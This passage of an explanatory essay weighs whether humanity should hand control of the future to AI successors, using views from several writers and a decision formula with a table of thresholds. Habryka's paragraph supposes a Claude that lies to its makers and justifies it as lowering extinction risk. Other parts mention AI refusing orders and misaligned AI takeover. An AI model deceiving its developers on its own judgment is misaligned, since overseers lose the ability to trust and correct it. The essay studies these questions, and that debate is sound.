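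He doesn't think it would be enough for people to stay in charge and take advice from AI. A beginner who could veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would make him play worse. Humans would also reject the advice that mattered most, he argues, since many people who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess. His second argument creates a problem for his proposal, because people who won't take an AI's moral advice seem unlikely to give it the power to act on that advice. He answers that people already accept something similar with future generations, and that rivals might agree to a handover because each expected the AI to take its side.

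### What is wrong with being replaced?

Bentham's Bulldog would still let humans keep the solar system and a large share of other resources after such a handover, while AI decided what to do with the rest of the cosmos. One way to bring this about would be to give digital minds political rights, since they could be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions. Keeping humans in charge would then mean denying the vote to almost everybody. He thinks people who object to humans losing voting power should worry more about that exclusion.

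This argument is strong only if the digital minds have interests, and people would have to decide whether they do before giving them the vote. Giving them the vote would also let whoever makes the most copies win the election. For example, a company could create a trillion voters who all wanted what the company wanted.

Some people would accept being replaced by much less promising successors. A reader of Christiano's essay said that even a paperclip maximiser wasn't that bad. He would prefer to live, but he could be happy that humanity had left a permanent mark on the universe. He expected our descendants in a million years to have values we would find almost as ridiculous as paperclips.

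Another reader answered that strange descendants might still want what we want. A caveman would be horrified that modern people have no caves, campfires or hunts, until somebody explained that they have houses, friends and plenty of food. Descendants who arranged atoms in eleven dimensions might be pursuing beauty, but a paperclip maximiser wouldn't pursue anything we care about. The first reader thought the comparison proved little, because uploads could differ from us far more than we differ from cavemen.

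Bentham's Bulldog makes a milder version of the same point. He doesn't think handing over to AI is a special threat to human values, because they will change a great deal over long periods unless somebody fixes them in place. But even if change is inevitable, some changes are better than others, just as parents who know their children will grow up to be different from them still care who raises them.

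Habryka objects to an earlier stage of the plan. If developers train an AI to have complicated goals of its own, they can no longer treat disobedience as a clear warning. A Claude that lied to its makers could say it did so to reduce the risk of human extinction, and some of them might believe it. If an AI trained only to obey told the same lie, everyone would see that something had gone wrong, and that might persuade people to stop. The opposite worry is that power-hungry people may give an obedient AI its orders. Several readers preferred Anthropic's approach because a Claude with its own values might refuse those orders.

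People may have an alternative to ruling AI or being replaced by it. MacAskill told Wiblin that developers should make superintelligent systems very averse to risk and pay them for their work, and that people should build institutions that let humans and AI systems make contracts both can rely on. This would postpone the question of who gets the distant galaxies.

### How the line moves with the alternative

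Christiano's definition of a good successor compares handing over with a 10% risk of extinction on the way to aligned AI. We can generalise this. Let v be the value of the successor on offer, where 1 is the value of what people would get if they waited and succeeded. Let r be the risk of losing everything by waiting, and f the value that would be left if they did. People should accept the successor only if

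$$v>(1-r)+r\,f$$

With r at 0.1, the successor has to be worth more than 0.90 if nothing would be left. If aliens would recover 84% of the resources and use them half as well as humans, f is 0.42 and the bar rises to 0.94. The bar falls as waiting becomes more dangerous:

| Risk of losing everything by waiting | f = 0 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
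| 90% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The middle column applies if waiting ends in a takeover by misaligned AI and Greenblatt is right that such a takeover would preserve 10–30% of the value.

At f = 0, Greenblatt's aliens, worth 0.5 to 0.9, become acceptable once r passes a threshold between 10% and 50%. An unaligned AI worth 0.25 is acceptable only if r is above 75%, and aliens worth 0.057, the illustrative score from Soares's odds, only if r is above 94%. So Greenblatt and Soares could agree about the danger of waiting and still disagree about whether aliens are acceptable.

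The bar cannot fall below f, however dangerous waiting is. If aliens are worth 0.5 and would take most of our resources anyway after a disaster, there is little point in handing over to them in advance. With f at 0.42, doing so would make sense only if r were above 86%.

The third reader in the 2026 exchange seems to think the danger is about that large. They expect humanity to kill itself with an AI no better than Claude in more than 90% of cases, so they think people should perhaps urgently try to make the most careful human superintelligent, although a very careful humanity would do better. At an r of 90%, a candidate with serious flaws can still be worth accepting.

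Bentham's Bulldog would change a different number. If people wait and succeed but then waste nearly everything, success is worth some smaller amount h on a scale where the best future is 1, and the condition becomes

$$v>(1-r)\,h+r\,f$$

With h at 0.01, r at 0.1 and f at 0, the bar is only 0.009, so an AI with a one-in-a-hundred chance of creating the best future would pass. But humans who wait can still hand over later. If they had a 20% chance of choosing a well-tested AI worth 0.5, h would be about 0.11 and the bar about 0.10, eleven times as high. His estimates therefore support an early handover only if people are unlikely to make a good one later.

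These risks can all change. If governments agreed to slow AI development and this cut r from 50% to 10%, the bar at f = 0 would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. A successor worth 0.7 would then go from a sensible choice to a bad one.
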